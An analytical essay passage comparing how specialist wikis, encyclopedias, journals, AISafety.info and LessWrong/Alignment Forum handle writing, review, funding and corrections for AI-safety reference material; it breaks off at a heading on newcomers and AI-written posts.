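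Stafforini's share of the edits is almost the same as Schreiber's on the nLab. The two counts cover different groups and periods, but they suggest that heavy dependence on one person is normal for a specialist wiki and need not make it fail. But people other than Schreiber make thousands of edits a year on the nLab, while the EA Wiki's list has 1,033 edits by people other than Stafforini, 71% of them by Aird.

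The evaluator was most concerned about reading time. Stafforini worked on the wiki for 20 to 35 hours a week. According to CEA, the wiki had 65,000 views and 1,800 hours of reading in the year to October 2021, or about 34 hours a week, so Stafforini was spending roughly as much time on it as all its readers together. He was also more experienced than most of them, so the evaluator thought his time was probably worth more per hour than theirs.

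A second set of figures, from Google Analytics, is inconsistent. The evaluation lists 68,627 page views averaging 1 minute 17 seconds, which comes to about 1,468 hours, but it gives a total of 1,016 hours. One possible reason is that the average left out the last page of each visit, which Google's software couldn't time, so it shouldn't be multiplied by every view. The evaluator called the two sources roughly the same, although 1,016 and 1,800 hours differ considerably. The extremes of both estimates imply that readers spent between 0.6 and 1.7 hours on the wiki for each hour of Stafforini's work. That range still supports the conclusion that reading time and working time were comparable, but the ratio is too uncertain to support a more precise one.

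By comparison, the evaluator's rough model of the whole EA Forum estimated about seven hours of use for each hour of staff time, with a range from three to 13. The figure fell to about two when the evaluator divided the credit among everyone who had put time in, including the people who wrote the posts. A forum looks very efficient because most of its text comes from people whose time doesn't appear on its budget.

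Reading time is also a poor measure of how useful a tag page is. One forum user pointed out that they might spend 20 seconds on a wiki page and then ten minutes on an article it listed. The page was still useful, as a search engine is, if it led them to a better article than they would have found otherwise. But this argument mostly favours the lists of posts, and the user doubted that detailed introductions added enough to be worth writing. They thought good introductions usually come from one person with a particular perspective, and that even on Wikipedia one or two editors often write most of a good article.

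### The case for waiting

The evaluator still thought CEA should fund the wiki. A reference work takes years to become useful, and since earlier EA wikis had failed, it would have been surprising if this one succeeded in its first year. The forum had been doubling in size annually, so each page might have many more readers later. Stafforini was well suited to the work and wrote quickly.

Some people did rely on it. Aird reported that he often sent articles to newcomers, which may be why he edited so many. He was improving pages he would use himself, much as the nLab's mathematicians do. Another forum user noticed that Google was using the article on iterated embryo selection, a proposed reproductive technology, as the summary at the top of its results. That user wanted to thank whoever had written it but couldn't find a button to do so.

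The argument for patience is stronger for the content, which can gain readers over several years, than for the volunteers. The festival had directly tested whether people would start editing if someone asked them, thanked them and offered prizes, and few continued. The forum later let people vote on wiki edits. Stafforini had expected this to help but saw no sign that it did.

Many potential contributors also didn't know the wiki existed. One long-term forum user discovered it by reading the evaluation, and another had never clicked on its tab. People came to the forum to read a few posts or publish one, and neither activity led them to the wiki. Commenters suggested featuring an article on the front page and automatically linking terms to wiki pages as people typed. These changes would probably have brought more readers, though those readers wouldn't necessarily have been willing to write.

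Paying Stafforini did not make up for the lack of thanks. In the months before the evaluation, his working week fell from 35 hours to 20. The evaluator suggested that he might be burning out, perhaps because he felt that people didn't appreciate the wiki. The evaluator concluded that Stafforini could probably find something more valuable to do, such as original research, and advised him to publish his longest articles as forum posts first to help his motivation.

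Stafforini later stopped working on the wiki. The forum staff member who had collected the commenters' suggestions was also leaving, and put them in handover notes for a successor CEA had not yet hired. The pages stayed online, and a reader asked whether people were still spending about as many hours reading them without Stafforini's work. If so, the wiki's cost per hour of reading was falling, as its defenders had hoped, but its articles were also getting older.

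## Checking what gets published

A reference site has to decide which of its writers' changes to keep. The edit that cut a premise from the EA Forum's page on instrumental convergence probably looked like harmless trimming, and nobody had to approve it. Some sites try to prevent such damage by having experts approve articles. Others require published sources or let users vote on edits, and LessWrong now also lets people who disagree write separate versions of a page.

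### Approval by experts

Nupedia, a free encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2000, had the most elaborate checks, with seven steps. An editor assigned the topic and found a lead reviewer, who examined the draft. The draft then went through an open review and two rounds of copyediting before final approval. The editors and reviewers were volunteers, and most had PhDs.

In *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, Sanger recalls that Nupedia's first article, on atonality, passed review in June or July 2000. By early winter 2001 Nupedia had about 25 approved articles and perhaps 150 drafts in progress. Most of its advisers did not want to be involved with a wiki, so he and Wales launched Wikipedia separately in January 2001, and it had 3,900 articles by May.

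People were interested in Nupedia, and about 2,000 were on its announcement list. Sanger concluded that he had been right to want experts in charge but wrong to expect volunteers to work through so many steps. The advisers eventually agreed to a two-step process in which an editor would pass a promising article to a reviewer, who would accept or reject it. Sanger believes this would have produced thousands of articles very quickly. Nobody tried it, because Wikipedia was taking up his time and the company that employed him could no longer pay him.

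Scholarpedia gives some idea of what might have happened. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich launched it in February 2006 with a fairly short review process. An expert invited by the editors or elected by the public wrote each article, and two anonymous reviewers checked it. Others could then propose changes, which took effect only if the article's "curator", usually its author, accepted them. Open Access News' *more on scholarpedia* (2006) reports that the reviews were also meant to let authors list their articles as peer-reviewed on their CVs.

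This worked much better than Nupedia. By 2009 Scholarpedia's authors included sixteen Nobel Prize winners, and by November 2021 it had 1,812 peer-reviewed articles, about 115 a year. But it added only four articles in the next 13 months, and seven in 2024. Its rule about changes also makes every article depend on one person, the curator. If the curator loses interest and nobody takes over, nobody can accept readers' corrections.

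Sanger tried again with Citizendium, a wiki that opened to the public in March 2007. Contributors used their real names, and their articles went online without prior approval. Editors with relevant expertise could later approve an article as correct and balanced. The Signpost (2007) counted 31 approved articles that July out of about 3,170, or about 1%.

Approval also depends on which experts take part. A practising chiropractor led the work on Citizendium's articles about chiropractic and vertebral subluxation, the spinal problem that chiropractors say they treat. Other people edited the articles too, and *Citizendium analysis* (The Signpost, 2007) describes the approved versions as compromises, but a reader who saw that experts had approved them might not have guessed that a believer in the treatment had led the work. AI risk has the same problem because many of the people who know the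 arguments best work on reducing the risk, while people who find the subject misguided often don't study it closely enough to count as experts.

Citizendium's *CZ:Statistics* shows that the site grew by 26,000 words a day in May 2008, its best month, and by fewer than 1,000 a day in 2012. The median article shrank from 562 words in July 2007 to 142 in October 2014. Approval can't have caused much of this decline, because articles could appear without it. In *A few notes about Wikipedia’s article “Citizendium”*, the site's founder, Sanger (2026), blames the closed sign-up that it adopted after vandals attacked it, and also mentions its tiny budget. He adds that the site is still running, with more than 15,000 articles. Sanger says he is biased, but the sign-up rules are a plausible explanation. By 2007, anyone who disliked them could write for Wikipedia instead.

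A publication can keep requiring expert approval for a long time when an institution supports it. Stanford University has published the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy since 1995. Experts write and maintain the entries, and other experts review them. The encyclopedia had 1,774 entries by August 2022.

### Why Distill's editors stopped

Distill's editors checked articles about machine learning and also helped to write them. Few researchers could design the interactive diagrams the editors wanted, so the editors coached them. In Distill (2018) the editors reported that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article, on top of their regular research jobs. By then the journal had published 12 papers and had 2.9 million views, about 240,000 per paper, with an average of 23 citations per paper.

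But an editor who had spent weeks improving an article had to decide whether to reject it, and some authors got slow and indecisive answers. The editors formalised the review process in 2018 and began recruiting. In July 2021 they paused the journal anyway, and the pause became indefinite.

Distill (2021) gives several of the editors' reasons. Their help sometimes amounted to co-authorship, but an editor who accepted the credit authors offered could no longer judge the article independently. The editors were also among the few people able to write for Distill, but they held back several of their own articles because critics saw such articles as a sign of corruption. They had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose, which was to use peer review to win academic respect for unusual formats. In their experience, open-minded institutions respected good work wherever it appeared,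 and the journal didn't persuade conservative ones. Authors were held back by the effort and by the need for a rare combination of scientific and design skills. Several volunteers had also burned out.

Much of this effort went into diagrams and prose that a plain wiki wouldn't need, so we can't tell from Distill how much work fact-checking alone takes. But Distill shows what can happen when the same few people write, teach and judge, and a site about AI risk would probably have that problem too.

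### Sources instead of reviewers

Wikipedia has no reviewers who must approve an article's claims. Under its verifiability policy, anyone who adds a statement that others are likely to dispute must be able to cite a reliable published source for it. Another rule forbids original research. Sanger says this rule began at Nupedia, where enforcing it led the Classics editor to leave. A separate notability policy limits which subjects get their own article, usually to those with substantial coverage in reliable sources independent of the subject.

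Any editor can enforce these rules by removing text, and editors argue about disputed cases on a discussion page. They mostly have to judge whether a source is reliable and supports the sentence, which they can often do without knowing the subject, whereas Nupedia needed a specialist for every article.

The results are better than many people expected. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 pairs of science articles, and they found an average of about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Jemielniak and Aibar's *Bridging the Gap Between Wikipedia and Academia* also describes a 2012 study of mental health articles, which rated Wikipedia's information highly in comparison with *Britannica* and psychiatry textbooks, although the articles weren't very readable.

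Jemielniak and Aibar wanted to persuade professors to contribute to Wikipedia, but they acknowledge the main weakness of these studies, which is that each covers a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia, typically in one specialised subject. Psychiatry and much of science also have textbooks that editors can follow. Even on climate change, which the public often argues about, a study of Portuguese Wikipedia found that articles tended to reflect the scientific consensus. AI risk has no such consensus, and even the reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed widely. Good results on schizophrenia are therefore weak evidence of how well the same rules handle AI risk.

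Wikipedia's rules also make it hard to use ideas first published on forums. Wikipedia generally rejects self-published sources, including blogs, forum posts and other wikis, because anyone can publish one. It makes an exception for established experts whose work on the subject has already appeared with reliable, independent publishers, but even their self-published posts can't help show that a subject is notable.

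For example, an editor writing about the off-switch argument can easily find a source for instrumental convergence, because Bostrom discussed it in a book from a university press. The objection based on clearer shutdown instructions came from researchers at Google DeepMind, who published their study as a forum post. One editor might add it under the exception for experts and another might remove it, and both would have a reasonable case. If no other source covers the objection, the article may present the 2014 argument without one of the better recent replies.

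The notability rule was one reason for building a separate EA wiki. When forum users discussed the plan in 2021, one thought that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, could already have had a Wikipedia article. "Patient philanthropy", the idea of investing money now to give away later, seemed less likely to qualify. A site meant to collect a field's newest reasoning can't wait for independent coverage, even though waiting filters out many ideas that nobody will remember in two years.

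Editors also cut material that isn't false. The essayist Gwern writes in *Proposal* that he stopped editing Wikipedia partly because other people kept deleting interesting quotations, funny captions and amusing details.

### Votes on edits

LessWrong and the EA Forum let users edit their wikis without prior approval and vote on individual edits. The LessWrong team hoped the votes would reward good contributions and encourage more of them.

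*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* reports that this "didn't quite work out", and Stafforini saw no sign that votes increased engagement on the EA Wiki. Neither gave before-and-after figures, so these are impressions, though they come from people who had wanted the feature to work.

Voting on an edit takes more effort than voting on a post, because the voter has to open the page's history, compare two versions and know enough to tell which is better. *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (Sempere, 2021) lists 3,175 edits by festival participants. Two votes on each would have required 6,350 comparisons, and most of the votes would have gone to Stafforini and Aird, who were already committed.

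The LessWrong team also noticed that the votes, even if they had worked, wouldn't have shown whether a whole page was good, because a bad page can have a long history of good small edits. In 2025 the team replaced the votes with likes for whole pages. Unlike the votes, a like doesn't affect anyone's karma. It moves the page up the site's list of concepts, and everyone can see who gave it.

People may like a page for different reasons, though. One reader pointed out that the page for Rationality Quotes had 136 posts filed under it but no likes, so it appeared far down the list. The reader suggested ranking pages by (likes + 10) × (posts + 10). Rationality Quotes would then score 10 × 146 = 1,460 and rank above a page with 50 likes and ten posts, which would score 60 × 20 = 1,200. A team member preferred to rely on people's judgement, since they could like a page for its text, its list of posts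 or because the concept mattered. That is a reasonable way to order a list, but it makes likes a poor check on accuracy, because a page can collect them for its list of posts while its text contains a mistake.

### Competing versions

Lenses, a feature LessWrong took from Arbital, let people who disagree about a page each keep their own version. Anyone can add a version as a new tab, and the tabs appear in order of likes.

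Encyclopedia founders had considered similar ideas. One of Wales's business partners and some early Nupedia contributors wanted several articles on each topic, each from a different point of view, but Wales and Sanger preferred a single neutral one. Citizendium had optional pages for signed, possibly biased articles by experts and for student and advanced versions. The Signpost's *Citizendium 2* (2008) found that most of Citizendium's well-developed articles made limited use of these pages.

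The LessWrong team argued for lenses in the comments on its announcement. Someone who knows a subject well often looks at a wiki page and thinks they could write a much better one. But if they replace it, the previous writer will probably want the old version back. With lenses, the newcomer can write a separate version, which moves to the front if readers prefer it. This way nobody loses any work, and pages don't have to sound as if a committee wrote them.

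Gwern made the main objection to lenses before LessWrong introduced them. People who dislike Wikipedia's demand for consensus keep starting wikis with several versions of each page, and Gwern knew of none that had really succeeded. These wikis have so few editors that the extra versions are soon abandoned. A split in the Spanish Wikipedia gives this some support. In 2002 its 20 to 25 daily contributors left to start their own encyclopedia, mainly over advertising and American control. According to *‘Good luck with your WikiPAIDia’* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011), the Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year. It later reached almost 700,000 articles, while the breakaway site stopped growing at around 45,000. Lenses should do less harm than the split did, because all the versions share one site and one set of readers.

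Gwern proposed keeping a shared entry that anyone could edit, with signed entries below it that only their authors could change. Writers could organise their thoughts in their own entries, and other people could copy the best parts into the shared one. Habryka replied that writers also disagree about which pages should exist. He thought wikis did well on subjects with an obvious structure, such as video games, where the developers have already divided everything into levels and enemies. AI risk has no such structure. One writer might want a page on the off switch, while another would cover the same material under corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. Gwern answered that a signed entry wouldn't need a shared page above it, but readers would still have to work out that the two pages overlap.

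Some LessWrong users weren't sure what lenses were for. One took them to be personal perspectives, and another thought they were versions for different audiences, such as programmers and beginners. If versions for different audiences contradict each other on the facts, one of them needs correcting, but personal perspectives may contradict each other on purpose, and the reader has to decide between them.

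Likes may not help much with that decision. On a site where most regulars take AI risk seriously, a sceptic's version could be accurate and still end up as the last tab. Each extra version also has to be kept up to date. If a page on the off switch had three versions, somebody would have to add each new shutdown experiment to all three.

The lenses on the guide to Bayes' rule came from Arbital, so they don't show whether anybody will write new ones. The LessWrong team announced lenses without usage figures. One early user had to ask how to create a lens, because the menu at first showed no options.

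### Strictness and output

The projects differ enormously in how much they published.

| Project | What an article needed before it went online | Articles | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | Coaching and peer review | 12 by August 2018 | 10 |
| Nupedia | Seven steps | 25 by early winter 2001 | 14 |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | An expert author and expert review | 1,774 by August 2022 | 65 |
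| Scholarpedia | An expert author and two reviewers | 1,812 by November 2021 | 115 |
| Citizendium | A contributor using their real name | 25,167 by October 2014 | 3,100 |
| Wikipedia | Nothing | 18,000 after one year | 18,000 |

Every project that required review before publication produced fewer than 120 articles a year, while the two that didn't produced thousands. But review can't explain all of the differences. Scholarpedia published about eight times as fast as Nupedia, with fewer steps and more credit for its authors. Citizendium let articles appear without review, as Wikipedia did, but published far fewer, and many were only a few sentences long.

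A reference on AI risk doesn't need thousands of articles. Gertler thought a flourishing EA wiki might have 500. Reaching that number would take about 35 years at Nupedia's rate but a little over four at Scholarpedia's, so moderately strict review would be practical if the site could find the reviewers.

A platform could also publish freely and check only the pages that matter most. Distill's editors came to favour a similar approach for research papers. They suspected that reviewing the important and controversial ones would catch more errors than reviewing everything, and had seen reviewers work far harder when they thought the result mattered. Citizendium's 31 approved articles were far too few for a general encyclopedia, but 31 carefully checked pages could cover most of the central arguments about AI risk. Somebody would have to recheck them whenever the arguments changed, and volunteers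 who agree to one review haven't committed to doing that.

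## Paying editors to answer questions: AISafety.info

AISafety.info tried paying people to write and correct its pages. The project began as Stampy, a bot in founder Rob Miles's Discord group chat. The bot passed on questions viewers had left under his YouTube videos for people in the chat to answer. Volunteers later collected the answers on a website. A karma scheme once ranked these answers, but by 2023 reviewers decided which ones to publish. Some people thought the Stampy character would put off serious readers, so the volunteers also built a more sober version of the site, which became AISafety.info.

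In February 2023, AISafety.info announced its first paid fellowship for writers and explained its unusual format. Lists of frequently asked questions tend to be too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. AISafety.info first shows readers a few example questions. Clicking on one opens the answer and brings up related questions, which open in the same way. Readers can also search in their own words, and can ask the editors to write an answer if there isn't one yet.

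Because readers choose what to open next, a writer can finish one answer without listing prerequisites or planning a reading order, as Arbital's writers had to. But this means each answer has to make sense to someone who has read nothing else on the site.

### From question to published answer

In June 2023 AISafety.info held a three-day "write-a-thon". Its guide for participants uses the example of somebody who wants to write about Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of describing an agent and its surroundings. The writer searches the site, finds no published answer, and clicks "I'm asking something else" to see any unfinished answers, each with a link to a Google Doc. If nobody else has claimed the document or done much work on it recently, the writer enters their name in a shared table and in a comment on the document. If no document exists, they ask for one on Discord.

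Answers are usually a few paragraphs long, with links to longer sources. During the event, each answer had one main author, who had the final say over the text, while others commented and suggested changes. Authors could use a language model to write the first draft if they said so and knew the subject well enough to notice anything the model had made up. They could then open a discussion on Discord and alert a group who had agreed to give feedback. After a lot of feedback, an author who was highly confident in the answer could alert the reviewers, which was the usual way to get it onto the site.

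In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the AISafety.info team invited readers to click the edit button on any published answer and leave comments in the Google Doc behind it. They most wanted to hear about factual and logical errors, especially ones that weren't obvious.

Each document also has parts that readers don't see. The one behind *What is this site about?* has a heading for alternative phrasings of the question and another for related questions, which controls what appears when a reader opens the answer. The editors used a scratchpad at the bottom to plan another article on who writes and funds the site, and to note that the answer resembled an existing one, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?" Duplicates are a problem here too, though a regular editor can probably keep track of a few hundred answers.

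This arrangement removes several obstacles that had discouraged Yuan from writing for Arbital, since writers get a topic from the question and others working on the site read their drafts.

### What the money bought

The first fellowship offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. The second, from July to October 2023, paid the same and had at least five places. AISafety.info chose the second group mainly by what they wrote at the write-a-thon, which offered $2,200 in prizes, and how much they helped other participants. This selection method was close to the test that Arbital's team never ran, because applicants had to write an article before anyone relied on them to write more.

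Five fellows cost $37,500 for three months. At 40 hours a week, each earned about $14 an hour, which is low for a researcher in San Francisco but may appeal to a recent graduate or someone in a cheaper country. The team worked remotely from several countries. Ashgro, a charity that receives grants on behalf of such projects, helped work out how to pay the team, according to plex, the project's coordinator, in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*.

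The team advertised the work as a way for aspiring researchers to learn the field. That made the job more attractive, but it also meant newcomers would write many of the answers and need help from more experienced reviewers. At the soft launch, the team was still looking for specialists to advise on answers in their own areas.

By the autumn of 2023, AISafety.info had received about $100,000 for fellowships, according to its funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*. About $46,000 came from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. At its soft launch that October, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft.

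That comes to about $360 for each live answer. This overstates the price of an answer because the fellows also worked on drafts and improved volunteers' answers, but it also leaves out all the unpaid work. If the average answer had 400 words, the live text was about as long as the EA Wiki in 2021, and it had cost roughly twice as much. For the extra money, the project got a team of five to ten people working on the content instead of depending mainly on one person.

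Pay also got people to write pages that few volunteers would have chosen. The team published monthly lists of new answers during the first fellowship, and one of these, AISafety.info's *Stampy’s AI Safety Info New Distillations #3* (2023), includes a set on how people from different backgrounds could help with AI safety. Such pages are useful to newcomers but unlikely to do much for their writers' reputations. A style guide and a shared group of editors probably also made the answers more consistent in tone, though nobody seems to have measured this.

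Almost none of this money went to software. Volunteers programmed the site, and at the soft launch the team said the interface had "room for improvement" and asked for someone to lead the redesign. They had applied to Lightspeed Grants, another funder, for money to pay developers, but had not yet succeeded.

### One text for every reader

The team wanted one link that people could send to a beginner, a sceptic or a would-be researcher. One early reader, who had no expertise in AI, started with the "New to AI Safety" section and soon got stuck. The text described AI systems as "increasingly capable", but the reader wanted to know what they were capable of and what kind of systems they were. The next sentence predicted superhuman skill without explaining how a machine might attain it.

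A team member agreed that this passage needed a little more text and some links. They added that any text for all audiences is a compromise, because it can leave gaps in its reasoning, become too long or cover too little. Expandable answers were meant to ease this by putting the detail behind a click, but the three kinds of reader need different details. The beginner wants to know what "capable" means, while the sceptic wants evidence that superhuman skill may come soon. A would-be researcher may want neither, and would have to read past both to find the links to current work.

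The same reader disliked the glossary, which underlined a term like "AGI" every time it appeared and showed a definition when someone hovered over it. Defining only the first instance would look tidier, but the team member worried that people who met the term later on the page might not realise it had been defined earlier. That risk is greater on a site where readers open answers in any order.

Another reader liked the content but found the tabs confusing. Closing a question left open the questions it had brought up, so the page became more cluttered with every click. The only ways to clear it were to edit the web address or click the logo and start again. The reader couldn't tell which question had led to which, and some seemed unrelated to the one above them, so it was hard to finish a subject. The reader suggested colour-coding the tabs or using more levels of nesting.

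The team member accepted most of this and said they already planned to change how questions opened and closed. They thought the apparently random questions might be left over from earlier clicks, or have a connection to the subject that wasn't obvious, and asked for an example in case there was a bug. Someone else proposed that the page scroll to show the whole answer after a click. The reply was that nobody had noticed the problem before, and now it seemed like the worst thing about the interface.

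On the EA Forum, a reader of AISafety.info's announcement said they had wanted to build something similar, with a questionnaire to guide people through the main concerns and points of debate. Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule worked a little like that. A questionnaire could separate beginners from would-be researchers at the start, but somebody would then have to write and maintain a route for each group.

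Sceptics present a further difficulty that better navigation can't solve. The site says it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction rather than argue for a particular policy. Its answers should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, and represent all the major positions when those researchers disagree. But an answer could follow this rule and still leave out the best objection from someone outside the field who rejects the whole subject. The funding application also acknowledged that the site could lead people to make worse decisions if the field's common views were wrong, or if readers came away believing only that AI would be very powerful.

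The team eventually redesigned the site. The March 2026 home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info*, opens with the claims that smarter-than-human AI may come soon and could lead to human extinction. Readers can then choose "Wait, AI will do what?" or "I need more arguments". Four short articles below set out the basic case, and separate sections cover advanced topics and ways to help. Beginners and would-be researchers now have clearer places to start. But a sceptic who thinks the existing arguments are bad may not want more of them. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* mentions a separate list of reasons why AI safety might matter less, but the home page doesn't link to that list.

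### After the soft launch

Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, reported 15,000 unique visitors in the 30 days before the soft launch, and another estimate from 2023 was about 20,000 a month. That is roughly 500 to 670 people a day, well above Arbital's readership at its height. Kaas cautioned that the number was a poor guide to longer-term traffic, since the team had hardly promoted the site. Visitor counts also don't show how many people read an answer, or whether it cleared up their confusion.

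The soft launch was meant to bring in corrections from LessWrong and the EA Forum before a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel. AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* records 120 points for the announcement on LessWrong and 57 on the EA Forum, so regulars there liked the idea. Reviewers could publish individual answers, but the full launch, which would bring in most of the readers, had to wait until Miles, the project's quality control manager, was satisfied with the site. He also had his own videos to make. Hiring more editors couldn't do much about this bottleneck, because it gave Miles more text to judge.

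Caution made sense because Miles had spent years earning his viewers' trust, and sending them to poor answers might have damaged it. But the site also needed ordinary readers to help identify the poor answers, because people on LessWrong already know most of the basics. Arbital's team had faced a similar choice when it delayed promotion until the product was ready.

In 2025 the team posted copies of selected articles on the forums. EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials* lists one from February with nine points and no comments. Two more, listed in LessWrong's *AI alignment intro materials*, appeared in April and May and received 10 and 13 points, also without comments. These scores are weak evidence of the quality of the writing, because most regular users of both sites don't need an introduction. The articles were meant to be links that people could send to a confused friend. Algon,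 a team member, conceded to one critic that they might not suit the EA Forum and that the team had probably failed to explain whom they were for.

The forum copies did attract a few useful corrections. One reader objected that an article seemed to treat predictions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as expert opinion. Algon agreed to make the distinction clear and suggested a footnote on the site's track record. Another reader challenged a claim about self-driving cars. Algon removed it from AISafety.info while looking into the evidence and promised to update the forum copy too, but warned that the team wouldn't keep updating forum copies, which meant outdated versions would stay online.

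The site grew little after the 2023 fellowships, from 280 answers that October to a little over 300 in February 2025, although the team had also been rewriting older ones. It was still adding articles a year later. Alignment Research Feed lists one from February 2026 on representation theorems, which describe when a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes fit a simple mathematical form. The topic will interest some would-be researchers, but few beginners are likely to ask about it.

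Money had become scarce by then. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship, twice what five fellows had cost for three months. AISafety.info's team wrote that "Stampy is about to die" in *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal that was online in May 2026. The team had cut its usual costs from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew. It had committed to finishing a better chatbot and a video with Miles. With another $40,000, it hoped to keep going for three or four months, write more articles, translate the best ones and make short videos. The appeal had raised $395, enough for about two days at the reduced rate.

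Larger funders gave some support, part of it indirect. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024* describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which helps to build or maintain about 15 projects, including AISafety.info. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for the same organisation. The announcement covers most of that year's grants and doesn't include AISafety.info itself. For its 2026 round, the fund lists $17,000 for AISafety.info from the investor Jaan Tallinn, alongside a grant from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn's share would cover nearly three months at the reduced rate, or about six weeks at the usual one.

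A three-month fellowship suits a funder who wants new pages by a certain date. But corrections like the one about self-driving cars can arrive at any time, including after the fellowship ends, and an editor has to be there to look into each one.

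## Discussion forums: LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

On a forum, authors usually handle corrections to their own posts. Their names are on the posts, and most objections arrive while they are still thinking about the subject, so nobody has to pay an editor to wait for objections. Authors also get credit for what they write, and they often get replies within hours from people whose views they know.

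Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, compared this with academic life in a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure quotes. As a philosophy student, he had limited success discussing advanced AI with other students and professors. He also wrote academic papers on it, but each took ten times as long to write as a post, then years to publish, and more years to get replies from anyone he didn't already know. On LessWrong he got feedback quickly. He wrote the comment to explain a $10,000 donation, so he was hardly neutral, but he described the same rewards that Yuan and the Lithuanian editor had missed on wikis.

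Posts are also easier to write when writers know their audience. According to LessWrong's FAQ, members build on many shared background ideas. Someone with a new doubt about the off switch can link to an old post on instrumental convergence and go straight to the doubt. On Arbital, they would have been asked to list requisites. Readers who don't know the background have to catch up on their own.

Some people will even pay to write. In November 2025, 41 writers spent a month at Lightcone's campus in Berkeley for Inkhaven, a programme that required them to publish a post every day. It brought in $2,000 to $4,000 per person, although about half needed financial help. AISafety.info, by contrast, had paid its fellows $2,500 a month to write. The comparison is a little unfair, because Inkhaven's residents were buying company and practice and could choose their own subjects. The residents wrote about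 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that month. If they all kept to the schedule, they wrote over 1,200 posts, so most must have appeared elsewhere.

### Decline and relaunch

Forums can also lose their writers. Yudkowsky started LessWrong with his essays from Overcoming Bias, a blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main authors, and the site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's software. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, began putting most of his work on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its earlier level.

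Habryka instead blames the old software and the lack of moderators. The relaunch in late 2017 doesn't show which explanation is right, because LessWrong got new software and a full-time team at about the same time as Yudkowsky serialised a new book there. Activity recovered and then held steady, even though Alexander, one of the site's best-known early writers, still wrote mainly for his own blog. After the relaunch, someone had the job of noticing and fixing problems, which nobody had done consistently during the decline.

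### A second forum for researchers

The same team opened the AI Alignment Forum in 2018. Lightcone estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to learn enough from public material to understand and contribute to alignment research, if they could do it at all. People learned the subject by talking to a few researchers, mostly around MIRI and Paul Christiano. Lightcone estimates that by 2020 many people could get a workable start by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts. Rohin Shah, co-author of the diagram of cruxes, said that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching material from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. These are impressions, and 3 out of 10 is still low, but they suggest that ordinary posts reduced research debt somewhat before anyone had organised them.

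Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Everyone else writes on LessWrong, and members or moderators can promote good work from there. Alignment Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong, marked with an omega, and a vote from someone with voting rights on both sites changes the post's score on both. An outsider can therefore join a discussion without permission, while researchers with little time can read the smaller site. The experts here choose from posts that people are already reading, whereas Nupedia's writers had to wait for expert approval before anyone saw their work.

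Some of this work has reached universities. A donor to Lightcone recalled watching David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, introduce students to his field with a LessWrong post. The post described the "logit lens", a way of seeing which word a language model would predict partway through its calculations.

### Votes and the front page

A user's karma is the total score of their posts and comments, and it determines how much their votes count. Users can click for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong one. LessWrong team member jimrandomh lists the weights, some of which are below.

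| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point |
| 100 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 25,000 | 2 points | 10 points |
| 500,000 | 2 points | 16 points |

One strong downvote from a user with 25,000 karma cancels ten normal upvotes from newcomers. Vote weight rises slowly at high karma, though. A strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma counts less than three times as much as one from a user with 1,000.

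The list of latest posts combines score with age. LessWrong took its formula from Hacker News, a site where programmers share links, and *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) gives that site's version:

rank = (score − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Hacker News then multiplies the result by penalties for certain kinds of post. Leaving those out, two invented posts compare like this:

| Score | Age | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Rank |
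|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 hours | 6.3 | 25.2 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 46 hours | 39.8 | 1,062 | 0.037 |

The newer post ranks well above the older one with about a tenth of the points. The older post would need a score of about 1,077 to match it. LessWrong can set the two exponents differently, so these numbers illustrate the formula rather than actual front-page positions. LessWrong also adjusts scores by subject. Users can raise or lower the ranking of posts with any tag, and by default the site favours posts on rationality and on how the world works, a change the team made when AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

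Moderators decide which posts are eligible for the front page. These posts should interest most of the site's readers, avoid recent news and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, which the default list of posts leaves out. Moderators also pick about three posts a week to "curate", and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 there were more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half of them, or more than 15,000 people, opened the email. Arbital at its height would have needed between two and a half and ten months to get 15,000 visits.

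Comments have a karma vote and a separate agreement vote, which the team was still calling an experiment in July 2022. A reader can upvote a comment worth reading, which moves it up the page, and still mark it as wrong. Posts have only the karma vote.

### Newcomers and AI-written posts

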